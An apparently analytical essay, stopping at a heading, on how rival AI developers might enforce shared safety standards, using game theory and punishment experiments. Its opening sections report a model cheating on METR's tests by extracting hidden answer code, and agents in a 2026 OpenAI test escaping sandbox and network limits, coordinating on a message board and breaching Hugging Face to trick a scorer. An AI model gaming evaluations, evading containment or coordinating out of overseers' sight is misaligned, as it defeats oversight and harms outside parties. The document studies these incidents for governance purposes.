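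METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a rule for classifying behaviour. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

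METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks no longer had any data. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

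Suppose a common standard required extra security for any model with a horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first rule and covered under the other two, for the same behaviour. The choice of rule also affects which company appears to be ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. A duty that depends on having a clear lead, like Anthropic's, could therefore depend on how an outside tester scores a rival's cheating.

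Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring ordinary work, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But if the concern is what a model could do to a computer system, a clever exploit is evidence of ability. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model it assessed was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion was sensible, but another assessor might have weighed the same evidence differently.

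### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for resistance to attempts to bypass their safeguards, obedience to higher-priority instructions, invented facts and scheming. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and ability to undermine oversight. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests.

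Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but it was concerned about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the hierarchy of instructions but somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

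The clearest difference in values was over how models should handle uncertain facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in OpenAI's tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI gave them credit for avoiding false statements but thought so many refusals made them less useful. Its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and more testing would not settle that.

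The exercise gives some reason to hope that rivals can examine each other honestly, though no penalty depended on the results. It also covered the companies' models rather than their conduct, so neither developer had to decide whether the other had been negligent.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face raised that issue. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, mainly with a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

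Much of the evidence about OpenAI's conduct comes from the period before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. Early in July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had identified and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board. The agents found new routes on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

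OpenAI's own description of the breach changed. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July as a "security incident during model evaluation". A month later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called it a warning shot, attributed it partly to misaligned models and admitted that weaknesses in its response to early signs had contributed.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents jointly. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online,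 although it also described their efforts to satisfy the scorer. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The difference in emphasis matters because a developer's duty depends partly on what it could have foreseen. Researchers have known for years that AI systems look for shortcuts to a good score, so a rival could reasonably expect OpenAI to prepare for that. Hundreds of agents organising themselves to deceive a scorer was much less familiar, but the earlier message board had given OpenAI some warning that agents could cooperate across separate tests.

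The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's conduct. According to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026), their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI also chose the dates and could redact non-public information. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check key findings, but the fullest public account of what OpenAI knew and did comes from OpenAI itself. That account contains serious admissions, but it is a weak basis for a penalty.

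### Which rules would make it a breach?

No common standard bound the developers in July 2026. The table applies some possible rules, invented for illustration, to the facts that OpenAI reported.

| Possible rule | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's agents must never enter outside systems without permission | They entered Hugging Face's systems | Breach, however careful OpenAI was |
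| A developer must take reasonable steps to contain agents under test | OpenAI had tested its environment and fixed known routes, but had also seen earlier escapes | Disputed |
| A developer must monitor agents' written reasoning whenever a powerful model uses tools in a test | OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these tests | Breach |
| A developer must stop a test if agents get around its network limits | OpenAI let testing continue after the alarm of 27 June | Breach, two weeks before the attack |
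| A developer must have safeguards in place before it releases a model | The main model was not intended for release | No breach |
| A developer must tell an affected company within 24 hours of linking its agents to an attack | OpenAI made the link on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day | No breach |

X's rivals were arguing about the "reasonable steps" rule, and the facts of the real case partly support each side. In OpenAI's defence, the agents combined previously unknown flaws, and a test with every normal safeguard switched on would not have measured the models' full ability. Against it, OpenAI found afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the prompts and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. Some of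 the tasks also seemed to be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI has since adopted versions of the monitoring and stopping rules. It now requires monitoring in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Rivals could copy both rules into a common standard. But rules written after an accident are good at catching a repeat of it, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

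### Precise rules or broad standards

A precise rule, such as the 30-minute limit, is predictable and easy for rivals to apply in the same way. But it can miss dangerous conduct that its drafters did not imagine, or count harmless conduct as a breach. A broad standard such as "reasonable steps" can cover new situations, as Hadfield and Weingast argued, but each reader has to decide what is reasonable.

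Anthropic has moved from rules towards standards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the first version of its policy, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low. That gives engineers room to adapt, but a rival would find it harder to judge whether an argument is strong than to check whether a listed control exists.

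Some precise duties remain, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. A rival could easily check whether a report was published on time, but its conclusion might still be wrong. Precision has also been hard to maintain. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, then revised it four times by July, and two of the revisions changed the test for automated research. A shared rule that changed so often would lack the stability that Hadfield and Weingast's buyers needed.

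Lawmakers face the same choice. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions of a serious AI incident. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Those numbers are clear, but a breach that seriously affects 10,000 people could fall below both. The European Union's AI Act uses phrases such as "serious harm to a person's health", which cover more but give developers no measurable threshold. The paper points to EU rules for financial firms as a middle way. These combine several moderate thresholds, including effects on more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients and disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

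Under their own proposal, an assessor uses eight criteria to decide whether to escalate an AI incident internationally, issue an alert or take no international action. The assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. A few events, including help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of developer control, call for immediate escalation even if nobody has yet been hurt. The assessor then considers whether similar incidents belong together, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss exposed a wider weakness.

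Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real and structured incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The method worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. It worked less well for psychological harm spread across many users, because each conversation looked minor and the severity scale could not add up moderate harms of different kinds. Grouping related incidents helped, but someone still had to decide which incidents belonged together.

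Under these criteria, the agents' escape at OpenAI would probably have called for escalation as a loss of developer control before they reached Hugging Face, which is an advantage over a rule that waits for damage. But Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria to decide when countries should coordinate, so an incident's grade doesn't show whether the developer was at fault. A penalty based only on severity would spare a developer that ignored two alarms if its agents happened to do no damage, but punish one that took every sensible precaution if its agents still caused serious harm. The grade could instead determine the reporting deadline and the maximum penalty, with a separate judgement of the developer's conduct determining whether there is a penalty at all.

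That judgement depends on developers letting investigators in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, partly because people are more willing to report mistakes if they won't be punished for it. Even without a penalty at stake, METR and Redwood Research worried that their Hugging Face investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

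## How do differing safety judgements weaken enforcement?

More evidence would resolve some disagreements about whether OpenAI took reasonable steps before the Hugging Face breach, but no amount of evidence would resolve others.

### What the rivals may be disagreeing about

The simplest disagreements are about facts. A may believe that developer X's staff saw an alarm and ignored it, while C believes that the alarm never reached them. Logs and staff interviews can settle this if X allows access to them. Forecasts are also factual claims but are harder to check. X's containment might fail once in a hundred tests or once in ten thousand, and nobody can run enough tests to find out before the rivals have to decide on a penalty.

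Rivals who agree on every fact may still disagree about how the standard applies. For example, they may dispute whether X took "reasonable steps" if it tested its network limits thoroughly but ran no monitor. Evidence can narrow the dispute, since X's choice is harder to defend if every other developer runs a monitor during such tests. But evidence can't settle how far thorough testing makes up for a missing monitor. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision can then guide later cases.

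A and C may also accept different amounts of risk. Suppose both think a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harmful escape, and both expect it to help defenders repair software flaws. C would run the test and A would not, even though they agree on the facts. A standard could set a limit for both, say 1 in 10,000, and later disputes would be about whether a test met it. The limit would be a compromise between the risks A and C would accept, and evidence could not show that it was correct.

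A developer's safety judgement usually mixes facts, interpretation and tolerance for risk, so two developers might see all of a third's logs and still disagree about whether it had breached the standard.

### Developers that never join, or leave later

Differing safety judgements weaken enforcement even before any case arises. As the buyer-seller model showed, a developer will not contribute to penalties under a standard if the conduct it considers wrong rarely counts as a breach. Penalties against X need at least three of its four rivals to take part, so they fail if more than one declines.

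A standard can also protect a developer less in practice than on paper, because potential offenders misread it. If the standard condemns half of what A objects to, and developers wrongly believe they are complying in one in five of those cases, it deters only 40 per cent of the conduct that worries A. Hadfield and Weingast think an enforcement system can absorb such errors if they are not too common. The punishers still agree, so they penalise the offender and the standard keeps its force.

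A developer that joined willingly may later find that the standard no longer suits it. For example, a developer that sells only chatbots might accept a standard that barely covers agents, then find it inadequate once agents become its main product. The text of the standard would be the same, so the other developers could easily miss that this developer's view of it had changed.

The possibility of this drift makes penalties a worse investment even before anyone leaves. In the earlier example, A paid $2 million to join a penalty and received protection worth half a million dollars a year, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that only A, B and C are willing to penalise X, and the system fails if any of them leaves. If B and C each have a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both stay is about 90 per cent. A's effective discount factor falls to 0.81, and the protection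 is worth $2.2 million, slightly more than it costs. If each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, the protection is worth only $1.3 million and A should not pay for it. A fourth willing rival would allow the system to survive one departure.

### Why a missing penalty becomes hard to read

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, when a buyer doesn't join a boycott, the only possible reason is that the standard no longer suits that buyer. But if everyone knows that buyers sometimes read the standard differently, another possible reason is that the buyer honestly believes no breach occurred.

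An invented example shows how much information is lost without a ruling. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that C has quietly stopped supporting the system. X then commits a real breach and C does nothing. If a ruling had declared the breach, and every supporter always acted on rulings, A could be certain that C had withdrawn. Now suppose there is no ruling, and a supporter recognises a real breach only 80 per cent of the time. A should then put the chance that C has withdrawn at 36 per cent after C fails to respond once, 74 per cent after a second failure and 93 per cent after a third.

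A therefore has to decide how many absences to accept before concluding that C no longer supports the system. If a single absence ended the system, it would probably collapse at the first real breach even with four loyal rivals, because the chance that all four would recognise the breach is only 41 per cent. If A waits for several absences, C can skip two penalties and save $4 million while A is still unsure. These figures also assume that C's mistakes are random. If C has a settled view that monitoring is optional, it will stay out every time that question comes up, and A will learn even less from those absences about whether C still supports the system as a whole.

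Hadfield and Weingast suggest, but do not prove, that the buyers might keep cooperating if they waited for several failed boycotts before giving up. They expect the limits to be "potentially sharp" because the buyers would need more rounds of costly boycotts to convey the same information.

Some evidence suggests that people become more patient when errors are possible. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, describe an experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette in which pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Some players saw a signal of their partner's choice that could be wrong, and did not know what signal their partner had seen about them. They were slower to retaliate than players with perfect information, and cooperated about as often. However, each player in a pair can retaliate effectively alone,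 while a developer that wants to penalise X also has to guess how the other rivals interpreted the same events.

### Five developers judge a sixth

This illustration uses invented numbers and adds a developer to the running example, so five developers must decide whether to penalise a sixth. Each of the five judges correctly with probability 0.8, whether or not there was a breach, and their errors are independent. A penalty has no effect unless at least four of them join.

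Suppose five developers independently judge whether another has committed a breach, and each acts on its own judgement. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and a penalty is effective only if at least four impose it. All five recognise a real breach 32.8 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and exactly four do 41 per cent of the time (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2), so a real breach leads to an effective penalty 73.7 per cent of the time. An innocent developer suffers an effective penalty 0.7 per cent of the time, when at least four of the five wrongly judge that it committed a breach.

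The developers could instead agree to follow the ruling of a single body that is also right 80 per cent of the time. Or they could pool their five judgements and all follow the majority.

| How the five decide | Effective penalty after a real breach | Effective penalty on an innocent developer | Loss needed to deter a breach that saves $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone, and all five must join | 32.8% | 0.03% | $36.7 million |
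| Each acts alone, and four must join | 73.7% | 0.7% | $16.4 million |
| All follow one ruling that is 80% accurate | 80% | 20% | $20.0 million |
| All follow the majority of their five judgements | 94.2% | 5.8% | $13.6 million |

The last column depends on the gap between the two before it. A developer that breaches the standard raises its chance of a penalty from the innocent figure to the guilty one, so the penalty deters if

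(chance after a breach − chance if innocent) × loss > saving.

Under the single ruling, developers penalise real breaches more often than when they act alone, but deterring a breach takes a larger penalty. This is because even a careful developer has a 20 per cent chance of being punished, so it gains less by being careful. Developers who follow the same ruling also make the same errors together, and false sanctions become about thirty times as common.

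Much of the benefit in the last row comes from accuracy. When five independent judges are each right more often than not, their majority is right more often than any one of them, a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. But if each developer were right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the accused had supplied misleading evidence, the majority would be right even less often, 32 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer. If the developers disagree about how much risk is acceptable, a vote shows only what most of them prefer.

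The five could also require four votes before issuing a ruling. They would then penalise 73.7 per cent of real breaches and 0.7 per cent of innocent developers, the same rates as when they acted alone. But the ruling would also require the fifth developer to join the penalty, so if any of the five failed to act, the others would know that the failure didn't come from an honest reading of the case.

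In principle, the developers could make up for unreliable enforcement with a larger penalty, as the last column implies. Experiments suggest that this may not work well. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, found that potential violators in a laboratory game responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riders often escaped. A system that needs all five developers to reach the same judgement separately could have this weakness, however severe its penalty.

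### When the judgements are not independent

Rival developers may make the same mistakes because they hire from the same pool of researchers and may rely on the same outside evaluator. In the Hugging Face case, they would also have relied heavily on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew.

Suppose that in half of all cases the five developers rely on one shared report and all reach the same judgement, which is right 80 per cent of the time. In the other half they judge independently, as before. Majority rulings then punish 87.1 per cent of real breaches and 12.9 per cent of innocent developers. If each developer instead decides for itself whether to join a penalty, and at least four must join, 76.9 per cent of real breaches are punished, but the share of innocent developers punished rises from 0.7 to 10.3 per cent. Requiring four to join protects innocent developers when judgements are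 independent, because four independent mistakes are rare. A shared source of error removes much of that protection. If the developers always shared their errors, both methods would punish 80 per cent of real breaches and 20 per cent of innocent developers, the same as a ruling by one developer.

Developers might also misreport what they believe. If each developer decides for itself whether to penalise a rival, one that makes a false accusation spends its own money and achieves nothing unless three others join. A false vote is more tempting if a majority binds everyone, because it can make the honest developers pay too. Suppose two of the five always vote "breach" because they would gain from slowing a rival down. An innocent developer is then safe only if all three honest voters clear it, so the chance of a false sanction is 48.8 per cent. If two developers always vote "no breach" because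 they run similar tests themselves, the group punishes only 51.2 per cent of real breaches.

Requiring four votes would cut false sanctions to 10.4 per cent despite the two false accusers, but it would also let any two developers block every ruling. No voting threshold protects equally well against both problems, so the choice depends on whether the developers have more reason to accuse or to shield each other.

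### Experiments with unreliable information

Economists have studied this kind of problem with public goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits the whole group. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns most by keeping their own money. Players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings. When players have accurate information about what others gave, these penalties usually raise contributions because players mostly punish those who gave little.

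In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni ran an experiment in Bonn with 192 people, in fixed groups of four that played ten rounds. Each player received a separate signal of what the others had contributed, which resembles developers acting on their own judgements. Depending on the version, the signal was accurate always, 90 per cent of the time or half the time. A wrong signal showed a random number, and two players could see different numbers for the same person. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

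Players punished more often as signals became less accurate, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected doubt to make them more reluctant. Players punished on 12.8 per cent of occasions when signals were always accurate, 17.5 per cent when they were 90 per cent accurate and 25.2 per cent when they were right only half the time. Each punishment was somewhat milder, but total spending on punishment still rose. Average contributions out of 20 were 16.8, 16.4 and 11.3 respectively. Players who had contributed at least the group average tended to give less after being punished, and the researchers found no sign that unreliable signals softened this reaction.

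Players earned an average of 31.2 units a round when signals were right half the time, compared with 36.7 when signals were accurate. In a version with the same unreliable signals but no punishment, contributions imply earnings of about 35.3, so the players would have been better off if nobody could punish. Even the 10 per cent error rate reduced earnings to about the level without punishment, although it barely changed contributions. Grechenig and colleagues concluded that lawmakers may do well to demand strong proof before allowing sanctions, even if that sometimes means no sanctions.

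The five-developer calculation assumed that each developer penalises only when it believes there was a breach. These results suggest that people sometimes punish without that belief, at least when they punish on their own behalf. Baumann and Friehe's third-party punishers did take the quality of the evidence into account.

In another experiment, all players saw the same record, even when it was wrong. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), groups of three played 50 rounds in which each player contributed all or none of 20 tokens. In the versions with errors, each contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. Each point spent on regular punishment took three points from its target, up to a limit. Each point spent on strong punishment took six, without a limit. The table gives average earnings per round.

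| Punishment available | Accurate record | 10% of contributions recorded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 25.5 | 23.5 |

When the record could be wrong, regular punishment raised contributions from 4.0 to 9.6 tokens, but the cost of punishing outweighed the gain, and earnings fell from 22.0 to 19.1. That fall was not statistically significant in a direct comparison of groups, but it was in a regression using all the data. Strong punishment raised contributions to 16.0 and left earnings about the same as without punishment. Ambrus and Greiner also found that players who were punished despite contributing became less likely to contribute in the next round. Sharing the record did not prevent this harm, because the whole group saw the same errors and turned against the same innocent player.

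Pooling judgements also helped in a later experiment, though for a different reason than in the five-developer calculation. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, compared three ways of punishing in groups of five, with 480 participants and the same 10 per cent error in the public record. In the first, each player decided individually whom to punish. In the second, the players followed the choice of one randomly selected member. In the third, they punished a member only if at least three of the other four voted for it, and all four then paid for the punishment, including anyone who had voted against it.

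With errors in the record, average earnings per round were 58.0 under voting, 50.9 under individual punishment and 45.9 under the random member. Voting hardly changed how much players lost when the record showed no contribution. It mainly stopped people from punishing players whose record showed a contribution, which they had often done out of spite or retaliation. Average losses for these players fell from 2.1 points a round to 0.2. The vote could not correct a wrong record, because every voter saw the same one. Errors still reduced earnings under voting from 65.2 to 58.0.

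The random member resembles the single ruling in the calculation because it coordinates everyone behind one person's view without improving that view. It did not raise contributions or earnings significantly above those under individual punishment. Fischer (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, likewise found that giving one player the sole power to punish did not increase cooperation but did protect cooperative players.

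Group votes do not always produce more cooperation than individual punishment. They produced less in an experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues, which Ambrus and Greiner mention, where players changed partners after every round. Frontier developers deal with the same few rivals year after year, so the experiments with fixed groups are probably the better guide.

Markussen and colleagues let groups of five choose between punishing each other and paying a fixed fee for a computer that automatically fined anyone recorded as a free rider. A 10 per cent error could make a free rider look like a contributor, or a contributor look like a free rider. Errors cut earnings by about 20 per cent when players punished each other and about 12 per cent under the computer. About half the groups chose the computer when both systems had accurate information, about 70 per cent when both had errors, and about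 30 per cent when only the computer had errors. People were willing to give up their own power to punish, but their choice depended on accuracy. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, also found that support for central punishment depended partly on whether it spared cooperative people.

In all these experiments, players were unsure about facts. None had to interpret a phrase like "reasonable steps" or defend a view about acceptable risk. Most were students with a few dollars at stake. Companies can hire investigators and argue with each other before acting, which should reduce errors, but they may also have stronger commercial motives to punish a rival.

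### How to use disagreement without letting it stop a penalty

The majority in the five-developer example outperforms its members because they make different mistakes. To get this benefit, developers should form their judgements before seeing each other's, for example by submitting written views with reasons. It would also help if they examined some of the evidence separately, because developers who all rely on one misleading report are likely to make the same mistake. The written reasons could show whether they disagree about a missing fact, the meaning of a rule or the acceptable level of risk. An auditor could look for a missing fact, but a dispute about acceptable risk requires a decision about the standard itself.

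A developer that disagrees with a ruling has some reason to doubt its own view. Suppose C thought X was innocent, but the majority of the five found a breach. If breach and innocence were equally likely beforehand and the other assumptions still hold, there is an 88 per cent chance that the majority is right. If a single body with 80 per cent accuracy had made the ruling, the chance would be only 50 per cent, because C's own judgement is just as accurate. C can defer to pooled judgements partly because they are probably correct. To follow a ruling that is no more accurate than its own judgement, C needs another reason, such as the value of keeping the system working.

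C could join the penalty and publish a dissent, so the others would know that it considers this ruling wrong but still supports the system. Developers that want to leave could give formal notice, so the others would not have to interpret their silence. Published dissents would also reveal growing disagreement early. If C dissented from four rulings in ten, the others could consider revising the standard before C gave up on it.

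Developers must also set disagreement aside when the ruling clears X. A penalty would then be a false sanction, so A should stop trying to organise one, even if A remains convinced that X was careless. A can still run its own tests more cautiously than X does and argue for a stricter rule in future cases.

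## Does the standard need an authority with the final say?

A developer that disagrees with a ruling but still joins the penalty accepts that someone else was entitled to decide. Calling that decision-maker a final authority can mean that it gives one answer in each case, that nobody can appeal its answer, or that it can punish whoever disobeys. National courts often have all three properties, but a body can have some without the others.

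### One answer, no appeal, power to punish

The table shows four invented arrangements for the case of developer X.

| Arrangement | One answer per case | No further appeal | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator fines X, and X can challenge the fine in court | Yes | No | Yes |
| A panel issues a ruling that nobody can reopen, and leaves penalties to the rivals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two panels can both hear the case, and neither has to accept the other's ruling | No | Yes | No |
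| Each rival decides for itself whether to suspend its joint project with X | No | Does not apply | Yes |

Coordinated penalties depend most on the first property. In the third arrangement, both panels' rulings are final, but if one panel clears X and the other rules against it, the four rivals are no better coordinated than before.

Appeals do less harm, provided that everyone knows which ruling counts in the meantime and when the process will end. Their main drawback is delay. Three rivals can take $15 million from X, which saved $12 million by its breach. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the penalty is equivalent to losing $13.5 million today if it arrives a year late, $12.2 million if it arrives two years late, and $10.9 million if it arrives three years late. A three-year appeal would therefore make the breach profitable. The rivals could suspend their projects while the appeal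 runs, but if X then won, it could not recover the lost time.

A final decision can still be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a game that has an official scorer. The players cannot overrule the scorer, but he is still supposed to apply the scoring rule, and spectators who know the rule can see when he gets it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, they would be watching a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

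C can therefore think a ruling against X was mistaken and still treat the case as closed. Developers can also predict most rulings by reading the standard, which they could not do if a breach were whatever the panel disliked. Hart thought a game could survive some bad decisions by the scorer, but if the scorer ignored the rule often enough, the players would in effect have stopped playing the original game.

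### The argument for a single arbiter

The case for one arbiter can be set out in six steps:

1. A penalty deters X only if at least three rivals impose it.
2. A rival will spend $2 million on a penalty only if it expects enough others to classify X's conduct as a breach.
3. A standard broad enough to cover unforeseen cases will have ambiguities and gaps, so careful readers will sometimes disagree about what it requires.
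4. The rivals therefore need a recognised process that picks one answer.
5. If two processes could pick different answers, the rivals would have to coordinate on which one to follow, and they would be back at the start.
6. One body must therefore be able to close the question.

Hadfield and Weingast use roughly this argument to arrive at "a unique arbiter able to resolve complexities, ambiguities and gaps", and they suggest that it explains why established legal systems usually have a single supreme court. In their account, the rules can be complex enough to support several answers, as long as there is an accepted way to choose one.

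Hadfield and Weingast prove only part of their argument. They assume that the classification is clear and that everyone can learn it before acting, then show that buyers can sustain a boycott. Clear and unique classification is therefore sufficient for enforcement in their model, but they do not show that it is necessary. They conjecture that a system can survive some ambiguity, and leave the question of how much to a later model.

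The step from five to six is also weaker than it looks, because the rivals could use a rule to choose between conflicting answers instead of relying on a single body. For example, they could agree that the first published ruling always stands. Step three applies only to unclear cases, so the rivals might need no arbiter if X had ignored a written deadline.

A rough calculation with the earlier buyer-seller numbers suggests that ambiguous rules might stop deterring the seller once each buyer, reading the rules for itself, misses about 10 per cent of breaches. Cheating once saves the seller $5, and each buyer that boycotts costs it $4.50. If both buyers kept enforcing after a missed boycott, the seller would lose more than it gained, on average, until each buyer missed about 44 per cent of breaches. But in Hadfield and Weingast's equilibrium, one missed boycott ends enforcement for good. The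 seller could then cheat both buyers whenever it had the chance, which is worth about another $16 if the rules had covered everything the buyers object to. The chance of that extra gain lowers the threshold to about 10 per cent.

So forgiving buyers can tolerate far more ambiguity. An arbiter would let them be strict about missing penalties while allowing for honest differences of interpretation.

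### A judge who cannot punish

The best-known model of a judge who cannot use force predates Hadfield and Weingast's by two decades. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) draws on the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe, and on the Champagne fairs, where traders from distant regions met. A merchant could deliver poor goods after a fair had ended, when its judges could no longer seize his property. Milgrom, North and Weingast asked why a ruling against him would matter.

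In their model, no two traders ever meet twice. Two honest partners each earn 1 from a deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If everyone knew what everyone else had done, patient traders could keep each other honest, because a cheater's next partner would punish him. But if traders know only about their own past deals, nobody knows whom to punish and everyone cheats.

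A judge who keeps records can restore honest trade in four stages:

- Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
- If one of them then cheats, the victim can complain, at a cost C, but only if the victim paid the fee.
- The judge establishes what happened and awards damages, J.
- The cheat can pay or refuse. If he refuses, the judge records it, and no later partner will trade honestly with him.

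Let α be what a cheat earns and f(J) what it costs him to pay the damages, which may be more than the victim receives. Honest trade is then an equilibrium if

(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

Damages must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make complaining worthwhile for the victim. But if they exceed the value of the cheater's future trade, he will refuse to pay and leave.

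One example in the paper is close to this limit. The fee is 0.33, a complaint costs 3, cheating earns 7, and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. Damages that cost the cheat 6 cancel his gain over honest trade and give the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheat's future trade is worth 0.67 × 9, or 6.03, so he pays. If he were slightly less patient, he would refuse. An industry body that fined X would have the same limit, because X would not pay more than its membership was worth.

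The fee also gives traders a reason to check their partners' records, which helps everyone else, because a trader who doesn't pay it cannot complain if his partner cheats him. AI developers could adapt this rule by hearing complaints only from members that had joined earlier penalties, so free riders would lose the right to complain.

Milgrom and colleagues show that a ruling can matter even if the judge has no power to enforce it, because the judge tells later traders what happened in a deal they did not see. But they assume that disputes are "perfectly and honestly adjudicated" and that everyone means the same thing by "cheat". As Hadfield and Weingast point out, traders who already agree on what counts as cheating need an institution only to share information. In the case of X, the rivals may know exactly what happened and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

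Milgrom, North and Weingast's 1990 model shows that a judge without force could sustain honest trade, but the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that one did. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private courts, enforced contracts at the fairs. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* reports that some researchers doubt whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Even the 1990 paper describes fairs that controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating there.

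### Automatic triggers

Developers could try to avoid an arbiter by writing rules that need no interpretation. For example, a rule could define any test that runs for more than an hour without a working monitor as a breach, and require every member to suspend joint projects with the offender the next day. This can work only if everyone has agreed on the trigger beforehand, all members can see the measurement, and the offender cannot alter it.

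Such rules work well for deadlines, security logs and required reports, but badly when the measurement involves judgement. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a trigger based on a model's time horizon could not apply until somebody had chosen how to score cheating. A developer could also comply with the letter of the monitoring rule by switching its monitor on for a minute every hour. If an outage destroyed the log, the members would have to decide whether a missing record counted as a missing monitor. Triggers can reduce the number of cases that need an arbiter, but they can't eliminate them.

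### A vote of the members

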